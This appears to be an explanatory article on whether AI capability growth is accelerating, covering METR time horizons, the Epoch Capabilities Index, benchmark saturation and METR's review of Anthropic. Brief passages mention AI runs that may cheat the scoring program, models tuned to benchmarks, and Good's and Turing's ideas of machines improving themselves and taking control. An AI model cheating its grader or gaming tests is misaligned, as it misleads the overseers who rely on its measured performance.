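# Whether AI progress is accelerating, and where it leads if unchecked

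## What "accelerating" means, and how pace differs from direction

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Most recent progress has come from large language models. These programs learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, then learn through further training to answer questions, write software and use tools. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest models. A new model can usually do things its predecessor could not.

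People disagree about whether AI progress is speeding up, and about where the technology is heading if nobody intervenes. The two disputes are easy to confuse because "AI is racing ahead" can express either worry. A technology can improve quickly at a steady pace, without accelerating. Even when its progress does accelerate, how people will eventually use it can remain undecided.

### Rate, acceleration and the choice of scale

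A system's capability is the range of tasks it can do and how reliably it does them. Researchers cannot observe capability directly, so they infer it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and turn the results into a number. The rate of progress is the change in that number per year, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. Progress can be fast without accelerating, like a car holding a steady 200 kilometres an hour.

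One widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes to do them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes.

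Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, going from 4 hours to 8 to 16. Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, since the first four months added 4 hours and the next four added 8, but it is steady when measured in doublings, at three a year. Both measures are correct. The horizon after $t$ months is $H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$, where $T$ is the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives $\log_2 H = \log_2 H_0 + t/T$, so steady exponential growth, which curves upward on an ordinary scale, is a straight line with slope $1/T$ on a logarithmic one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people tend to expect change to follow a straight line, which may be why steady doubling so often feels like acceleration.

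On the logarithmic scale, progress accelerates when the doubling time falls. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year ($2^{12/7}$), and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold ($2^{3}$). METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a seven-month doubling time since 2019 and a possible speed-up from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a change from seven months to four and calls it an acceleration of 7/4, or 1.75 times, the ratio of the new slope to the old. Comparing the yearly multiples instead, 8 against 3.3, gives 2.4 times for the same change.

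The choice of scale can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in published software. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted a trend to its scores from October 2024 to July 2026 and found that the odds of solving a problem multiplied by about 5.8 each year. At that pace, a line of models that starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would reach 85% after one year and 97% after two. The gain would shrink from 35 percentage points in the first year to 12 in the second, although the odds grew by the same factor in both. Scores on this test are now 96–97%, so even a much better model could gain only 3 or 4 percentage points.

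Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason to doubt that the logarithmic scale is the right one. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If models' underlying ability grew steadily, their horizons would grow quickly through this range and then more slowly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall, but their result means that a change in the growth rate can come from the tasks as well as from the models.

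### Three shapes an acceleration can take

Suppose a score that had been rising 10 points a year rose 20 in the latest year. At least three things could have happened. A discovery may have added 10 points once, after which the old pace will resume. The pace may have doubled permanently. Or the pace may have started rising and still be rising, say by 50% a year. The table projects these invented numbers forward.

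| Points gained after | Old trend | One-off jump | Lasting rise in slope | Slope that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 years | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 years | 30 | 40 | 60 | 95 |
| 5 years | 50 | 60 | 100 | 264 |

The three cases look identical after one year but differ widely after five. A one-off jump brings every later milestone forward by one year. A lasting rise in slope halves the remaining wait for every milestone, and a forecaster who notices the change can use the new rate. If the slope keeps rising, any forecast based on past rates is too slow, and its error grows over time. The extreme version is a hyperbolic curve, $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which goes to infinity at the date $t_0$. No real quantity does that, so fitting such a curve means betting that progress will keep speeding up until it hits a limit that the data do not yet show.

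Real records are short and noisy, so it is hard to tell these shapes apart. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and scored each curve on how well it predicted later models. Three of the measures showed acceleration, among them METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. This fit suggests a jump plus a lasting rise in slope, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as older ones. But several curves that bend upward continuously also did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

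Tests for acceleration can also give false alarms. Ho and colleagues built a detector that looks for a break in the trend and compares the slopes on either side. When they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that the recent gains are closer to a one-off. It treats capability as the product of a base model and a reasoning technique. On this account, base models had stopped improving quickly because scaling them up had become too expensive, and reasoning has sustained the trend since companies began to train for it explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Growth should flatten once that technique matures. The argument is reasonable, but it dates from February 2026 and the plateau has been slow to arrive. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving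 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported fast gains in the skills that matter for AI research.

The argument that AI progress will keep accelerating rests on feedback, in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this could compound very quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious, taking a speed-up that METR had just documented at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The feedback can be substantial without growing each round, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might still limit it.

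### What goes into progress

Whether a faster pace can last depends on what is producing it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by Inside Privacy, attributes recent advances to more computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Progress also depends on researchers, who find the better algorithms. They need compute to test their ideas, so compute contributes through experiments as well as through training the finished model.

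Effective compute is the amount of compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, using it is equivalent to keeping the old method and buying three times as many chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites estimates that over ten years raw compute grew about ten-million-fold and algorithms contributed a further factor of more than ten thousand. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grew at least a hundred-billion-fold.

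Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add, so faster algorithmic progress alone speeds up the growth of effective compute by a smaller proportion. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double that growth on their own.

Compute is fairly easy to count, but algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure and the estimates are loose. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Ho and colleagues later estimated a gain of 6 times a year, with a range from no gain to 50 times. With uncertainty this wide, the pace of algorithmic progress could double without anyone noticing it in public data.

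*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but lists its limitations. For example, a single multiplier cannot represent an innovation that might save a factor of two in a tiny model and a factor of ten in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that this problem is serious, because the innovations it tested that help equally at every size accounted for only about a tenth of the total gain. If most of the rest helps only in large training runs, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Effective compute also doesn't distinguish between doing old things with less compute and doing new things, and algorithms may be improving faster at the former.

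### Direction, and what "unchecked" means

None of these measures covers direction, meaning which capabilities developers build, whose ends those capabilities serve and who controls them. The distinction between pace and direction is older than the current debate about AI. *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development* (Stirling, 2009) complained that politicians speak of "the way forward" without saying which way. In Stirling's account, people debating technology keep asking "how fast?" and "who leads?" and neglect "which way?", "who says?" and "why?". Direction matters because a society cannot follow every possible path, and the one it takes can crowd out the others. Stirling (2014) added that regulators tend to ask whether a particular risk is tolerable, often when it is too late to change much.

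Hacking skill is an example of fast progress with an open direction. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. A model that can find software flaws can help owners repair them or help thieves break in. The success rate would be the same whether defenders or criminals got the tools first.

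"Unchecked" progress is progress that no one deliberately slows or steers. Steering here means acting on the course of the technology as a whole with a view to where it ends up, which companies' everyday choices about what to build and sell do not do. Unchecked progress can still slow down if chips or electricity run short. It also has a direction, which comes from whatever is profitable or technically easy. The speed-up that Epoch AI found is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies aimed at both, and both suit reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that work whose quality is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. This pattern could arise without anyone deciding that the world needed faster progress in mathematics than in, say, mediation or teaching.

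### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the paper to which most of this debate goes back, covers both pace and direction. Alan Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and at some stage take control, according to a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

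Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His argument establishes that such a machine could improve on itself, but an explosion also requires the improvements to keep coming at least as fast as before, and each one may be harder to find than the last. Cotra makes this point about present-day AI research. As the easy discoveries run out, the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Good's reasoning allows for progress that keeps accelerating, but whether that happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

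Good favored speed, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early. On direction, Good set only the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they could control it. If it met that condition, it would be the last invention people need ever make, according to the passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Three years before, Good (1962) had also touched on who should control such machines, and thought it desirable to eventually have only one, under the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. Good declined to predict what machines would go on to design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

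## Benchmark trends since 2023

An explosion of the kind Good imagined would first appear as a rising rate of progress. Detecting that rise requires a measure that can compare several generations of models, and few benchmarks can. Current models get almost everything right on tests that separated the models of 2023, and most 2023 models would have scored near zero on tests that challenge current ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by statistically linking many tests, and METR's time horizon does so by measuring tasks in hours of human work. Progress on both measures sped up around 2024, and most of the debate since then has been about whether AI improved faster in general or only on the kinds of tasks in these tests.

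### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Together they predict the model's score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

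A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope, which test designers call discrimination, sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming on unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Going from a score of 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. This means ARC-AGI separates similar models well, but only within a narrow range of capability.

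Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from a large table of scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end is compatible with a wide range of abilities. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. If GPT-4 was tested only on old benchmarks and a 2026 model only on new ones, models from the years between that were tested on some of each show how much harder the new benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues called their method a Rosetta Stone because of this linking.

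The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty score would not change its predictions, nor would doubling all those scores and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore set the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. A score of 150 or a gain of 15 points a year has no meaning by itself, but the ratio between two rates of gain does, because changing the units multiplies both rates by the same amount. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

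Giving each model a single number is a simplification. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that a single scale of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for people and hard for AI, so it fits four separate skills instead. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis in which benchmark scores reflected both general capability and a second quality that Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness". If some skills improve faster than others, the slope of the index depends partly on which benchmarks it includes, and Epoch AI keeps adding new ones.

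### The index since 2023

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and held the top score for about a year. According to the July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, no model since has led for as long, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Shorter leads could simply mean more competition, so the rate at which record scores rise is better evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the record scores and found that the rate rose in 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The pattern over those two years looks much more like a lasting increase in the rate than continued acceleration.

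The newest scores are higher than that trend would suggest. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, although Fable 5.2 did clearly better on real work from Epoch AI's own staff. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025. Fifteen months at 15 points a year would have raised the record to about 169, and the old rate of 8 points a year would have raised it to only 160. The two new models are about 5 points above the faster trend, or four months ahead of it.

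Two models are not enough to establish a second break. The estimates have margins of error, and the highest of several uncertain scores is more likely to be too high than too low. However, a further break may already have appeared inside Anthropic, whose internal version of the index, the AECI, turned upward in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines why.

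### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks range from looking up a fact to training a machine-learning model, and mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long each takes a person, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

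METR next runs each AI system on each task several times. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and human reviewers look at suspicious runs in case the AI cheated the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve for each system that relates the chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b \log_2 t$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how capable the system is and how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $t = 2^{a/b}$. If a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success, its odds are 1 to 1 on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

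The 80% figure matters to anyone who cannot easily check an AI's work, but it is the weaker of the two estimates. As METR (2026) explained in January, a curve with only two constants cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model starts to succeed at a few very long tasks, the curve flattens and can cross the 80% line at a shorter task, so the model's 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved.

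A model's 50% time horizon is closer to a measure of how many tasks of that length it can do than of its chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw. Running a model again after it fails will therefore often not produce a success.

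The human times also measure how long tasks take people who are new to the project. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who already knows the code. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI can replace a day's work by an experienced employee.

### Time horizons from 2025 to 2026

METR's first results, from March 2025, put the time horizon of the best model then available at about 50 minutes and the doubling time at seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The update also changed the estimated doubling times.

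| Models from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, a sign of acceleration. A doubling time of 89 days would multiply the horizon about 17-fold in a year. The new tasks barely affect the first row, because METR kept the old estimates for the oldest models.

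The table also shows how much the answer depends on the tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, though METR had not set out to change it. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but considers them an improvement overall.

Part of the apparent acceleration could also come from tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, which Nguyen and Fithian found hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, so its successors would have crossed it quickly even at a steady underlying pace. But growth stayed fast above that range, where longer tasks are harder for AI. On the expanded tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that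 November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

The next models came close to exceeding what the test could measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take the estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

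In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower one, a difference equal to almost 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so the measurement cannot show whether the model was ahead of or behind the trend. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few are left. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

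Saturation also makes small analytical decisions matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its 50% horizons for recent models by up to 20%.

A longer test is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. If four people each attempt a task that takes 100 hours, METR has to pay for 400 hours of skilled work to get a single data point, and some of the four may fail. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues released METR's attempt at a harder test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. The article also reports that more of the tasks are open-ended and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Estimated human times are less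 trustworthy than measured ones, and somebody has to judge the results of open-ended work. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours may not keep getting harder for AI at the same rate, in which case a doubling of the horizon would no longer mean what it does now.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A curve that bends always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit is poor evidence of acceleration. For this reason, Epoch AI judged the eight curves in its April 2026 study by how well they predicted the scores of later models. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indexes that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML. In the formulas below, $y$ is the score and $t$ is time in years.

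| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bt$ | No acceleration |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for others | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Line with an optional break | The data decide whether and where it bends | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | A slope that rises steadily |
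| Power law | $y = a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | A slope that rises at a pace set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | A slope that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite capability at a fixed date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for the following months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and checked again, repeating this until it ran out of data. This method, called expanding-window testing, tests each curve only on data later than the data used to fit it. The main score was the average error over six months, a period Epoch AI chose beforehand as a compromise between looking far ahead and having enough data.

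Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent model releases could create a false appearance of acceleration. It prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only record-setting models and one that filled in a value for every day, and the main conclusions held in all four. It then tested the ranking of the curves by removing individual models, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and checking whether another curve took first place.

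The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. It suits these data because it allows a sudden jump and a new slope afterwards. A smooth curve has to spread the jump over the months before and after, and if it bends enough to fit the jump, it tends to keep bending and overestimate later models. The split does have an unfair advantage, since researchers in 2026 knew which models to put on which line, and nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have known that. For the line with an optional break, the change had to be detected from the data.

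The three measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ECI includes many mathematics and programming benchmarks, and METR's tasks are mostly programming. If companies made unusually fast progress in those fields alone, all three would accelerate.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have recently trained models for different conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. But the data include only about a year from before reasoning models arrived, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

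### Why progress sped up in 2024

Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause. Before 2024, companies improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Starting with OpenAI's o1, they added reinforcement learning at scale, and the models learned to try alternatives and correct errors as they reasoned. This fits the reasoning split, because the new method could give an immediate jump and then further gains as companies put more computing power into it.

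The timing supports this explanation, as does the pattern across subjects, since progress sped up where computers can check answers. WeirdML fits too, though weakly. Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning and let models use much more computing power while answering. The benchmark data can't separate the effects of these changes, even though they have different consequences. If a model scores higher because it thinks for longer, each answer costs more, and users who can't pay for the extra thinking get less of the improvement.

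The faster pace has continued so far, at least on the ECI, where it held at about 14 points a year until September 2026 and the November models scored above that trend. If growth in reinforcement learning was driving the trend, progress should have slowed as reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold at little extra cost, but once the share is 50%, a tenfold increase requires buying several times as many chips. Other improvements may have taken over, or reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than people expected.

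### Training to the test

Companies know which benchmarks people watch, and can raise a score without making a model more useful. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have raised its model's horizon considerably by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

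One reader of that post replied that the exponential trend rests on six years of models and on similar trends in other datasets, so a weakness in 14 tasks cannot explain it. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though with very different time horizons. A critical article in Transformer, a publication about AI, disputes this defence. Many of the other datasets also use unrealistic tasks and guesses of how long they take people, and companies train hard for those tasks as well, so the errors could all skew the results in the same direction.

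Training to the test would exaggerate acceleration only if companies did more of it in later years, since a constant amount would raise every score without changing the slope. The amount probably increased in 2024, because reinforcement learning on programming problems is very close to practising for a programming benchmark. Such practice can still produce real skill, and a fair check is whether the gains carry over to tasks the companies had not seen.

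*Time Horizon 1.1* offers a partial check of this kind. If companies had only trained their models on METR's original tasks, recent models should have done worse once METR added 73 others. Their horizons rose instead. However, the new tasks came from the same collection as many of the old ones, so the result mainly rules out tuning to the exact original tasks. The ECI uses scores from companies' own reports, which may be selective. Epoch AI reduces this bias, but doesn't remove it, by also running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which it includes whatever they show. It accepts that tuning still inflates some scores, and sees signs that tuning is more common among models that anyone can download.

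### Few models and uncertain human times

*Time Horizon 1.1* covers 14 models, of which 11 set a record when they came out, and this is very little data for choosing between curves. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to METR's results and found that all four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

This is a serious problem for extending the trend by several years, but it matters less for the claim that progress sped up. Recent progress would be faster than before whether the slope rose once and stayed higher or kept rising. The ECI, which draws on many more tests, also suggests a speedup in 2024. However, Ho and colleagues found false alarms in more than a third of their simulations without acceleration, so a single detected break should not be treated as proof.

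The human times are another source of error. A contributor who wrote one of METR's tasks complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR also ignores failed human attempts, so if five people try a task and only the two fastest finish, the average time is too low.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

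The trend holds despite such large errors because it is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If every human time is wrong by the same factor $c$, a horizon $H$ becomes $cH$, and $\log_2(cH) = \log_2 c + \log_2 H$. The whole line moves up or down, but its slope stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one that can't be tested with the public data: METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. If experts overestimated the length of the longest tasks, horizons would have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

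Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that claims about acceleration need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. If the step from 140 to 150 on the ECI is a smaller improvement than the step from 120 to 130, progress might be steady or even slowing although the line gets steeper.

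Lewis is right that the data alone can't settle this. The ECI's even spacing comes from the formula Epoch AI chose, and another formula could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. But measuring tasks in human time doesn't obviously distort METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability from its successes and failures, on a scale that was not in hours, and their results almost exactly matched METR's horizons after a simple change of units. A claim that progress is "twice as fast" is therefore best read as a claim about a particular scale. Human working time at least has a practical meaning, since an employer who wants to hand a two-day job to an AI system cares whether it can do jobs of that length.

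### Work that is hard to check

The largest open question is how far the speed-up extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and there is no quick one for choosing a research direction or judging an argument. METR found in earlier work that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any maintainer.

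METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results show that models' judgment lags behind their programming, but there are no comparable scores from earlier years to show whether it is improving faster than it used to.

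Learning on the job is another weak point. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch AI found little evidence that models learned from their mistakes and played better in later games, as a person would. The finding predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also comes from a single round of results, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. It does suggest a limit on what long task horizons mean. An employee learns a lot during a month-long project, but a model that can't build on experience may handle many separate long tasks without getting better at the job.

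Such a weakness does not necessarily stop progress on long tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, models work alone for up to several weeks to recreate existing programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score by July was 56%. But the models can compare their version with the original at every step, so this is another task with checkable answers.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. For recent models, he uses horizons estimated by converting their ECI scores into METR's hours. At 80% reliability, these horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected, because the companies' staff know their projects well and METR's testers did not, and because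 the conversion extrapolates the trend beyond what METR has reliably measured, but a factor of 33 is a lot for these differences to explain.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. This bears more directly on acceleration because it concerns growth and not just the level. Four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. But if the difference in growth lasts, the benchmarks will have overstated how quickly AI is becoming useful for building AI.

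## Measurements inside AI companies

Naam's comparison used figures that OpenAI and Google chose to publish. AI companies know far more about their own pace than outsiders do, because they test models months before anyone else sees them and know how much computing power, staff time and AI assistance went into each one. They rarely share such records, but several came out in the second half of 2026. The most informative ones are about Anthropic, because METR visited the company and examined the data itself.

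### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic, at the company's invitation, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), though it does accept free use of their models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

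Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have METR's verdict but only part of the evidence behind it, one benchmark trend.

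### How much faster

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is the AECI, which Anthropic can use to score unreleased models.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
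| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4x |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The result depends a good deal on analysis choices, and the lowest rate they produce, 1.1, would mean barely any acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and no public evidence settles which is right. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are misleading and 1.9 is the better estimate.

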